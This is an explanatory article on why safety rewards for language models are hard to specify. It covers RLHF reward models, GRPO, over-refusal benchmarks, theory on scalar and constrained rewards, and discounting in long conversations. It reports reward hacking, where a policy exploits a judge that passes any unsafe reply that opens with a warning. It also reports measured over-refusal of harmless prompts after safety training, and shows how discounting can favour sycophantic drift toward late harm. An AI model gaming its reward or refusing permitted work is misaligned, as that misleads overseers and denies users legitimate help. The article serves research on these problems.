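# Why it is hard to write a reward that keeps a language model from producing unsafe text

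## How a language model is trained on a safety score

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule turns that output into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Chatbot developers apply this method to language models that can already continue text and follow instructions, partly to make their answers more useful and partly to make them safer, for example by making a model less likely to write abuse or help someone plan a crime. An early paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), describes models of up to 52 billion parameters trained to be both helpful and harmless, with scores derived from crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. People use judgement and context to decide whether a reply is unsafe, but the method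 needs a number for every reply, so a developer who wants a safer model has to express that judgement as a number.

### From a reply to a number

The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The model generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward is a single number, and the goal of training is to make it as large as possible on average. Training moves probability from some replies to others without editing any reply.

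Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous together, and why. A full answer names the combinations, explains the gases, and goes on to the amounts and conditions that produce the most gas. A safe partial answer names the products to keep apart and says what to do after an accident, but leaves out the amounts. A refusal declines to discuss the matter. Here are some invented scores for the three, between 0 and 1:

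| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the reward is the plain average of the two scores, the partial answer scores highest, which is probably what most people would want. If the reward is the safety score alone, the refusal scores highest. Helpfulness and safety rank the three replies in opposite orders. Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in real data, where a scoring model that they trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the developer combines the scores. The developer can, for example, average them or use a constrained Markov decision process, which maximizes helpfulness under a limit on expected harm.

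No team can score by hand the tens of thousands of replies in a training run. One common substitute is a reward model, a separate model that predicts which of two replies people (or another AI system) would prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual formula, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

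P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the partial answer scores 2.0 and the refusal 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted 82% chance that a person prefers the partial answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the person chose the partial answer and 1.70 if they chose the refusal. Over many comparisons, training moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely.

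The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward model of this kind has no natural zero and no score at which a reply becomes safe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set a zero by shifting the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The score also doesn't measure how harmful a reply is. A reply that people reject nineteen times in twenty ends up about 2.9 points below its rival, whether it is rude or gives a recipe for poison. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, but remarked that they had no good reason to, and that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

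The alternative to a reward model is a judge, an existing classifier or language model that grades the replies. Lambert describes a version in which a developer prompts a language model with grading instructions. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial classifier named Jev. For each reply to a harmful prompt, Jev returns the probability that the reply "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", and the reward is one minus that probability. The judge calls for a whole training run cost about two dollars, which partly explains the method's appeal.

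### The price of drifting

Reward models and judges are most trustworthy on text like the text that shaped them. Most recipes therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, and measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the replies that the current policy writes, find for each the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability under the starting model, and average. Training then maximizes

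average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the developer chooses β, the price of a unit of drift.

The divergence penalty is small when the policy drops an answer the starting model sometimes gave, and large when it adopts one the starting model would almost never have given. If the starting model gave the full answer one time in ten, and the policy drops that answer and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only 0.11. If the policy instead puts half its probability on a string that the starting model would have written once in a million tries, the divergence is 6.2. This asymmetry suits safety training on the whole, but it offers little protection against blanket refusal, because a chat model already refuses fairly often. Going from refusing one time in ten to always refusing produces a divergence of 2.3.

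The strength of the KL penalty depends on β, which is often tiny. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001, which would reduce the reward for the odd string by only 0.006 points, and they suspected that the penalty did nothing useful. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which reports on a model for mathematics, gives a value of 0.04. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes a training run that omitted the KL penalty so that the policy could explore more freely.

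### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Lee and colleagues later used for safety. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the expected reward with a second model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO instead uses the average score of several replies to the same prompt.

Each step begins by sampling those replies from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question; Lee and colleagues sampled 8 for each of 32 prompts. Suppose the eight replies to the question about cleaning products are two full answers, two partial answers and four refusals, and the reward is the plain average from the table. The rewards add up to 4.8, so the group mean is 0.6. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the reply's advantage: +0.2 for a partial answer, 0 for a full answer and −0.1 for a refusal.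 The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.12, which makes the advantages about +1.6, 0 and −0.8.

The algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of replies with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the gain from changing any token's probability too much in one step, and the KL term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. The next step begins with new prompts.

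A reply's advantage depends on the other replies in its group. In that step, the full answer, which included dangerous amounts, had an advantage of zero, so training made it neither more nor less likely. If the policy had written two full answers and six refusals, the mean would have been 0.525, the full answer would have had an advantage of +0.075, and training would have made the least safe of the three replies more likely. Every token in a reply also shares one advantage, so a dangerous sentence inside a long and otherwise excellent reply becomes more or less likely along with the rest of the reply.

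Now suppose that all eight replies earn the same reward, c. The mean is c, each advantage is c − c = 0, and the policy learns nothing about the task from the group. This happens whether the replies are all good or all bad, even if the scorer rated every one correctly. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the derivation and warns that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while it happens. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), when the reward is 0 or 1, the policy learns only from prompts whose replies get different rewards, and there are fewer of these as training goes on because more prompts get all 0s or all 1s.

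Safety training soon produces many groups of replies with equal rewards, because harmful replies become rare. If a model writes a harmful reply to a prompt one time in fifty, all eight replies in a group will be harmless 85% of the time. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the judge's verdict rounded to 0 or 1, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight equal rewards. With the unrounded probability as the reward, the share fell to between 70% and 75%. Other methods change the sampling instead. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists DAPO, which detects groups with equal rewards and samples again, and GRESO, which predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them.

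A finer score also has a drawback, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Eight refusals with safety scores between 0.97 and 0.99 can get advantages as large as if the scores had run from 0 to 1, and the policy then learns from whatever caused those small differences.

### One reply or a whole conversation

The return is the sum of all the rewards in an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

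The developer decides what counts as an episode. In the standard set-up for chatbots, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one reply. The prompt comes from a dataset, the reply doesn't affect the next prompt, and the discount factor γ is normally 1. The InstructGPT team trained its models this way. Bai and colleagues describe their training in terms of a longer episode, where each reply is one step, the full conversation is the trajectory, and the model receives a single reward at the end.

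Suppose the user who asked about cleaning products thanks the model for its partial answer, then asks about amounts, then about closed rooms. Each reply might pass a safety check by itself even though the replies together give the full answer. Training on one-reply episodes can penalize the last reply if the scorer sees the earlier turns, but it can't penalize an earlier reply for what the conversation led to. Training on whole conversations can do so, though a γ below 1 makes harm in a late turn count for less than the same harm at the start.

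### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered safely, as in the example. A safety score alone cannot detect it, so researchers usually test for harm and over-refusal separately. Lee and colleagues used two benchmarks for each. To test for harm, they used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, which measures attack success, the share of requests where a classifier labels the model's response as compliance. They also used StrongREJECT, which has 313 more prompts and its own grader, with lower scores indicating safer responses. To test for over-refusal, they counted refusals on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest and the 1,319 borderline prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench.

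Lee and colleagues' results show why one kind of test is not enough. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with the probability reward cut attack success on HarmBench from 24% to about 5%. But refusals of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 18% to 48% in one run and to 77% in another that differed only in its random seed, even though the reward for harmless prompts penalized refusing. On Llama, the same training lowered both attack success and refusals. Lee and colleagues graded one reply to each prompt on these benchmarks, so their tests would miss harm that builds over several turns.

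### Where the difficulties lie

The scores in the table were easy to invent. Specification is difficult in practice because somebody has to decide that the full answer deserves a 0.3 for this user and this question, and then score many thousands of other replies consistently.

Training on a score reinforces whatever the scorer rewards, including its errors. Bai and colleagues warned that a policy may exploit any weakness in the reward model to get more reward without behaving any better in the eyes of human evaluators. Reward hacking is the general name for raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. For example, if a judge passes any reply that opens with a safety warning, an unsafe answer that opens with one earns a high score.

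The third difficulty is discounting, which arises only when an episode lasts longer than one reply. The discount factor γ then determines how much a harm in the tenth turn counts against a pleasant first turn, even if the developer chose γ without considering safety.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these difficulties. Mathematical proofs can show which behaviour a given reward makes optimal, but under assumptions that real training only approximates. Labelling studies measure, before any training starts, how much people agree about what is harmful. Training experiments show how a model behaves when it is trained on a known reward, though the models are often small; the two that Lee and colleagues trained have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Deployed chatbots provide evidence from real users and long conversations, but Lambert notes that the developers of the leading models have not released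 full details of their training, so it is seldom possible to tell from a harmful reply which reward, if any, produced it.

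## Theory: what a single number can say about safety

The table of replies about cleaning products had one column for helpfulness and one for safety, but training needs a single number for each reply. A developer can easily choose a bad number. There may also be no good one, because some goals can't be expressed as maximizing the average of any number. Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about this for years, mostly with robots, games and animals in mind rather than chatbots.

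The argument depends on the reward hypothesis of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar reward. "Scalar" means that the reward is one number instead of a list. "Sum" means that a conversation is worth the total of the rewards for its steps. "Expected" means that a policy's score is its average over everything that might happen. Much of the trouble with safety comes from this averaging, which rates two policies with the same average as equally good.

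### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis. It claims that maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. It also says that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, and it treats methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

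Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected that weighted combinations can't reach every reasonable compromise. In the table, the full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the refusal scores 0.0 and 1.0. Suppose the only other reply the policy can manage is a clumsy partial answer that scores 0.4 and 0.6. It is the only reply that scores at least 0.4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the full answer beats the partial one when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.375, and the refusal beats it when that weight is below 0.5. Every possible weight falls into at least one of those ranges, so the partial answer never gets the highest reward.

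A defender of weights could reply that a policy that tosses a coin between the full answer and the refusal averages 0.45 and 0.65, which is better than the partial answer on both scores. But each user then gets either the dangerous amounts or nothing, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether averages are what matters.

Vamplew and colleagues also pointed out that no single number can represent some preferences. Their example is lexicographic ordering, in which the safer of two options always ranks higher and helpfulness matters only when the two are equally safe. They also reversed the point about special cases, arguing that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with a single entry.

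The remaining arguments from Vamplew and colleagues concern danger and maintenance. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and, to get more of them, learns to quarry stone, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues found this strikingly similar to the old thought experiment about a superintelligent paperclip maker that consumes all available resources. The comparison has little bearing on rude or dangerous text, but their argument about maintenance is more relevant. If the scores stay separate, a developer can see which trade-off produced a bad result and change it.

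### What an expected sum assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took neither side and worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They started from preferences between probability distributions over histories. For a chatbot, a history is a transcript. Four of their conditions are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for rational choice:

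- Completeness: for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent. "These can't be compared" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

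Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four acts as if each complete history h had a utility u(h) and the best policy were the one with the highest average utility. A reward follows at once. After each new step t, pay the change in utility that the step brought:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history (counting the empty one as zero). They may depend on everything that came before, though, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a system with limited memory might be unable to compute them. The usual theory works with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that they needed a further axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, γ(t), no matter which two histories they are. With all five axioms, and only then, a Markov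 reward and a discount exist that satisfy

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a closely related theorem for sums without discounting. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as settled by the five axioms. It is settled in the sense that we now know what we must assume to accept it.

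A reward that is a single number assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person who writes a reward function gives up all goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. A labeler might see no sensible way to rank a cruel reply against a slightly dangerous one, but a Bradley-Terry reward model scores both on the same scale.

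### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways a designer might define a task, namely as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that there are tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward can express.

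Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. In a conversational version, a user asks two questions. Each answer is useful and harmless by itself, but together they make up a dangerous procedure, so the developer wants the policy to answer exactly one of the questions. The reward depends only on the current question and the reply to it. Let the reward be x₁ for answering the first question and x₀ for declining it, and y₁ and y₀ for answering and declining the second.

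| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only the first | x₁ + y₀ | Yes |
| Answer only the second | x₀ + y₁ | Yes |
| Answer both | x₁ + y₁ | No |
| Answer neither | x₀ + y₀ | No |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₀ + y₁ + y₀, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher total than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works.

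Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Some of the sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. And they proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. Both limits matter for a chatbot, because its environment is its users, who vary.

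The two-question problem can be solved by letting the reward depend on the whole conversation. The developer gives a reward of 1 at the end if the policy answered exactly one question and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues trace the counterexample to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, and they report that Abel and co-authors later resolved it by enlarging the state. For language models, the result is therefore a reason not to score each exchange in isolation.

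### Priority, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. They require this because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

For tasks with several objectives, they proved that a scalar Markov reward passes this test only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. This excludes giving one objective strict priority over another, judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many scores reach a threshold, and maximizing helpfulness once safety has reached a threshold. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy reaches.

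A risk-averse person may prefer 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this attitude with a concave function of the total, such as its logarithm, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total that equals such a function of the original total on every possible trajectory. A designer can only rescale or shift the total. The intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much reward has already come in, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

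They also introduced modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what could happen as well as what does happen. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but unless the task is vacuous, no single reward can express it in every environment. A chatbot developer might want a model never to leave a user one innocent-looking question away from a complete recipe for something dangerous. Whether a reply breaks that rule depends on what users can ask next and how the policy would respond, so a reward that captures the rule for the simulated users in training may not capture it for real ones.

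### How far the theorems reach into conversation

Nearly all of these results assume a reward that ignores everything before the current state. But a language model and its scorer can both see the transcript, so the state can be the entire history. This changes more than the two-question example. Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their theorem on risk for problems shaped like a tree, where no state recurs and rewards come only at the end. They give it little weight because building the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment. A conversation with the transcript as its state is a tree, and the scorer can get that knowledge by reading the transcript. With γ = 1, a developer who wants to be risk-averse about total harm in a conversation can give no reward until the end and then set it to any function of the total. Silver and colleagues' remark about risk is fair if rewards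 can work this way. A reward that depends on the past also helps when objectives have different discount factors, the case named in the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023).

But however elaborate the reward for a transcript is, the policy's score is still an average over transcripts, and an average always satisfies independence and continuity. Strict priority for safety violates continuity. Let A be a helpful and harmless answer, B a harmless refusal and C a recipe for poison. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity then requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because any chance of C, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse than B. A huge penalty for C can lower the break-even probability of C to one in a billion, but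 no finite penalty can lower it to zero.

Strict priority for safety may not be desirable. Almost every informative answer is slightly more likely to cause harm than a refusal, so helpfulness would rarely affect the choice, and the policy would refuse nearly everything.

A developer might more reasonably want to limit risk, but this preference violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which carries over to a chatbot that may write harmful replies at most 1% of the time. Policy A is harmful 1% of the time and has an average helpfulness of 0.6. Policy B is harmful 2% of the time and has an average helpfulness of 0.9. The developer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If each policy is mixed half and half with one that always refuses and has a helpfulness of 0, the mixture with A has 0.5% harm and 0.3 helpfulness, while the mixture with B has 1% harm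 and 0.45 helpfulness. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B. Ranking policies by an expected sum of rewards cannot produce this reversal.

### The price of harm in a weighted sum

In practice a developer can simply put a price on harm. Write h for a reply's helpfulness, p for the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, and λ for the price:

r = h − λp

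Suppose that an answer has h = 0.9 and p = 0.02, while a refusal that points to a helpline has h = 0.2 and p = 0. The reward is 0.9 − 0.02λ for the answer and 0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal gets the higher reward only if λ exceeds 35.

The same penalty weight applies to everything else the policy writes. Suppose another answer is just as helpful and entirely harmless, but the judge wrongly puts its p at 0.03. With a weight of 35, the answer earns 0.9 − 35 × 0.03 = −0.15. The refusal again earns more, so an error of three percentage points is enough to teach the policy to refuse a harmless request.

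In general, the refusal gets a higher reward than the answer whenever p is greater than (h − 0.2)/λ. The table gives this cut-off for a very helpful answer and a moderately helpful one.

| Price λ | Cut-off for h = 0.9 | Cut-off for h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 3% |
| 35 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

A larger penalty for unsafe text requires a more accurate judge, and as the penalty grows, the model stops giving moderately useful answers before very useful ones. Other formulas, such as the product of helpfulness and safety, move the cut-off without removing it.

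The judge must be even more accurate if the reward accounts for severity. The formula penalizes a probable insult as much as an equally probable poison recipe. If the developer considers the recipe a thousand times worse and scales its penalty to match, the 2% cut-off falls to 0.002%, or two in a hundred thousand. Checking that a judge is reliable at that level would take well over a hundred thousand labelled replies.

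### A limit in place of a price

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the price with a limit. Each step brings a reward r and a separate cost c, and the developer looks for the policy that achieves

the largest E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and d is the highest expected total cost that the developer will accept. If an episode is a single reply, and c is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the expected cost is just the harm rate, and d = 0.01 means at most 1% harmful replies. People who disagree about safety can have a sensible discussion about 1%. It is harder to have one about a price of 35.

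The usual way to solve the problem brings the price back as something that training adjusts. Write J_r for the policy's expected total reward and J_c for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian is

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The policy changes so as to raise L, while λ, now called the multiplier, changes so as to lower it and never drops below zero. With a step size η, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

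With η = 100 and a limit of 1%, λ rises by 2 if the policy is harmful 3% of the time and falls by 0.5 if the harm rate drops to 0.5%. Between updates, the policy trains on r − λc, an ordinary scalar reward. Safe RLHF applies this scheme to language models with a separate cost model.

Running the procedure once and reusing the final λ as a fixed weight does not work. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), explains why, and the numbers from the weighted sum illustrate the problem. Suppose that all prompts are like the one with an answer at h = 0.9 and p = 0.02 and a refusal at h = 0.2, and that the limit is 1%. The best policy within the limit answers half the time, for a harm rate of exactly 1% and an average helpfulness of 0.55. The matching λ is 35. But at λ = 35 the answer and the refusal both have a reward of 0.2, so always answering, always refusing and every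 mixture in between are equally good. At 34 the best policy always answers and breaks the limit, and at 36 it always refuses, so no fixed λ singles out the policy that answers half the time.

The post makes the same point with a two-state example whose best policy has to randomize, whereas a decision problem with one fixed reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomize. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a wider class of goals that no stationary reward can express.

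The KL penalty helps a little, because it makes the policy shift gradually from answering to refusing as λ rises. With Bai and colleagues' β of 0.001, though, a policy that started with even odds of answering or refusing would go from answering 73% of the time to 27% as λ rose from 34.95 to 35.05, which is a very narrow range to hit when setting λ by hand.

An adjustable multiplier, λ, has to reach the same target through repeated correction. While λ is too low, the policy shifts towards answering and the harm rate exceeds the limit. λ then rises until the policy shifts towards refusal, after which λ falls again. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) describes such oscillations and overshoots as a known weakness of these methods. If training stops at the wrong moment, the developer gets a policy that exceeds the harm limit or refuses too much.

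### What an average limit permits

An expected cost is an average, so a low rate of harm on some prompts can offset a high rate on others. A policy meets a 1% limit if 1% of its replies to every prompt are harmful. It also meets the limit if its replies are never harmful on 90% of prompts and are harmful 10% of the time on the rest, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.

The bad tenth of prompts is unlikely to be random. One multiplier applies to all prompts, so training favors a harmful answer wherever it adds more than λ units of helpfulness per unit of harm. Those are the prompts where the user asked for the dangerous detail itself. The average also depends on the mix of prompts in training. If such prompts make up three tenths of real traffic instead of one tenth, the harm rate after release is 3%.

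Sun and colleagues defend limits on the cumulative cost, rather than on every step, partly by arguing that some agents can tolerate a certain number of violations. Their example is a video game in which the player survives a given number of attacks. That player also enjoys the rest of the game, whereas a person harmed by a chatbot gains nothing from its safe replies to others.

A developer can write stricter limits, but each still permits something.

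| Type of limit | Requirement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 1% harm over all prompts together | 10% harm on a tenth of the prompts |
| Per-prompt | At most 1% harm on every prompt | A harmful reply to a user who keeps retrying |
| Chance | At most 1% of conversations go over a set level of harm | Any amount of harm within that 1% |
| Worst-case | No harmful reply to any prompt | Only what the judge fails to notice |

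A per-prompt limit prevents low harm rates on some prompts from offsetting high rates on others, but checking it takes many samples. If a policy's true harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 sampled replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. An average limit needs 299 replies across the whole set of prompts, while a per-prompt limit needs that many for each prompt. Lee and colleagues sampled eight per prompt, and nobody can run the check on prompts that users haven't written yet. A per-prompt limit also still averages over replies to the same prompt. At a harm rate of 1%, a user who asks the same question a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. One compromise is to set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each category of prompt or type of harm.

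A chance constraint limits how often harm may exceed a set level, so it can rule out a policy that concentrates its harm in a few conversations. Suppose that one policy does 0.01 units of harm in every conversation, perhaps through a slightly tactless phrase, and another does a full unit in one conversation out of a hundred. Their average harm is equal, but a rule that harm may exceed 0.5 units in at most one conversation in a thousand allows the first policy and excludes the second. This rule fits into a constrained Markov decision process because the probability of exceeding a level equals the expected value of a cost that is 1 when a conversation exceeds it and 0 otherwise. Because the constraint is on an average over conversations, safe conversations can still offset dangerous ones.

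A worst-case limit allows no such trade-off. Sun and colleagues show that banning every violation is equivalent to setting a cumulative limit of zero, where each violation counts as 1. With d = 0, the update can never lower the multiplier λ, because the harm rate is never negative. A language model normally gives every possible reply some probability, so the harm rate stays above zero and λ grows until refusing scores higher than any answer the judge rates as even slightly risky.

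### The case for a single number

None of these results rules out a scalar reward that makes a safe chatbot the optimal policy. If the developer knows which reply should follow every possible transcript, a reward of +1 for that reply and −1 for any other makes exactly that behavior optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives this construction, and Skalse and Abate agree that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward.

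One can also defend the expected sum by questioning the preferences it leaves out. The developer with the 1% limit preferred policy A to policy B, then reversed that preference when both were diluted with the same refusals. Would that developer really give up a great deal of helpfulness to reduce harm from 1.01% to 1.00%? Perhaps the limit only stands in for a trade-off that nobody has worked out in detail. Strict priority for safety, taken literally, leads to refusing almost everything. On this view, the expected sum leaves out very little that a thoughtful person would want to keep. With the transcript as the state, the utility can penalize severe harm far more than mild harm, take account of what happened ten turns earlier, and penalize the last piece of a recipe because the other pieces are already on the page. Even the Lagrangian method trains the policy on one number at a time.

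This is a good defence against the claim that scalar reward can't express safety at all, but it is weaker on limits for individuals. Someone can consistently insist that no user should face more than a 1% risk, even if a less equal arrangement would do less harm in total. They care about who bears the risk, which an average over users leaves out.

Skalse and Abate's reason for looking at whole rankings also applies to the +1 and −1 construction. This construction ranks the ideal policy first, but training produces imperfect policies, and it ranks those by how often they depart from the ideal. An unusual greeting is therefore penalized as much as a recipe for poison. To rank imperfect policies sensibly as well, a reward would need graded scores for a vast number of replies, and the developer would need a way to obtain those scores.

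Vamplew and colleagues make a similar complaint about scalar rewards in general. They argue that even if some scalar reward would produce the right behaviour, people may not be able to design it, and that separate objectives are usually easier to write down. For example, a squirrel may maximize a single reward called "survival", but that doesn't help anyone build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour.

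## Theory: what discounting does to safety in a long conversation

Scoring a whole conversation requires deciding how much each turn counts. A discounted return weights a harm n steps ahead by γⁿ relative to the same harm now. If γ is below 1, a policy can raise its score by delaying a harm without reducing it.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, since a reward 20 steps ahead keeps 36% of its weight and one 39 steps ahead keeps 13.5%.

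One can also read γ as the chance that the conversation continues after each turn. If users had a 5% chance of leaving after each turn, the average undiscounted total reward would equal the discounted total, at γ = 0.95, of a conversation that never ended. A discount factor of 0.95 is therefore reasonable for a service whose users leave at that rate. But if the training conversations already stop when users leave, discounting counts their departure twice, and harm to a user who is still there at turn 40 gets about an eighth of the weight given to harm to a new user.

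### Turns and tokens

A step can be a turn or a token, and similar values of γ have very different effects in the two cases.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Distance to the harm | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 per turn | 20 turns | 39 turns | 13.5% |
| 0.999 per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | about 0.005% |

If replies average 250 tokens and only the model's own tokens count as steps, 10,000 tokens is 40 replies. The two harms are then about equally far away, but the one discounted per turn has roughly three thousand times the weight of the one discounted per token. At that reply length, a γ of 0.999 per token equals about 0.78 per turn, and matching 0.95 per turn requires about 0.9998 per token.

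Long reasoning makes the problem worse. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and reply in each turn, a discount factor of 0.999 per token leaves a harm in the next reply with 13.5% of its weight. Per-token discounting also rewards padding, because each extra token in an early reply delays later penalties and so shrinks their weight.

### A harm that pays for itself

Suppose a user wants the model to agree with a belief that becomes more dangerous as the conversation goes on. Going along earns 0.05 at each turn from 0 to 39. At turn 40 the model writes something harmful, at a cost of 5. The other course is to disagree at the start, which earns 0 throughout. Without a discount, going along comes to

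40 × 0.05 − 5 = −3

and with γ = 0.95 it comes to

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰)/(1 − 0.95) − 5 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87 − 0.64 = +0.23

So training on the discounted return favours the harmful course over the harmless one. The result depends heavily on γ:

| γ per turn | Return from going along |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.42 |
| 0.95 | +0.23 |
| 0.96 | +0.03 |
| 0.97 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | −1.69 |
| 1 | −3.00 |

The sign changes at about 0.961, and nothing about 0.95 or 0.97 would warn a developer that they lie on opposite sides of it.

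A larger penalty can restore the right order, but how large it must be depends on when the harm comes. At γ = 0.95, a harm at turn 40 needs a penalty above 6.8. If the pleasant turns continue until a harm at turn 80, the penalty has to be nearly 60. The same penalty applies undiscounted at turn 0, so raising it to deal with late harm causes over-refusal in the early turns. With a penalty of 60, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores lower than a refusal worth 0.2 as soon as the judge puts the answer's probability of harm above 1.2%.

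The example assumes that the early replies commit the model. A policy that went along for forty turns and then declined to write the harmful reply would earn more reward than both courses at any γ above 0, and training could find it if the model could still decline at turn 40. It may be unable to, because a language model continues the transcript it is given, and after forty turns of agreement the most likely next reply is more agreement. Setting γ to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem either, since more than a hundred pleasant turns would outweigh the harm even without a discount. Any sum of rewards allows this, but at γ = 0.95 it takes only 35 turns.

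### A limit that late harm can slip under

A constrained Markov decision process has the same weakness if it discounts the cost. Let each harmful reply cost 1, with γ = 0.95 and a limit of 1 on the discounted total. A policy that is safe through turn 58 and harmful at every turn after that has a cost of

0.95⁵⁹/(1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.97

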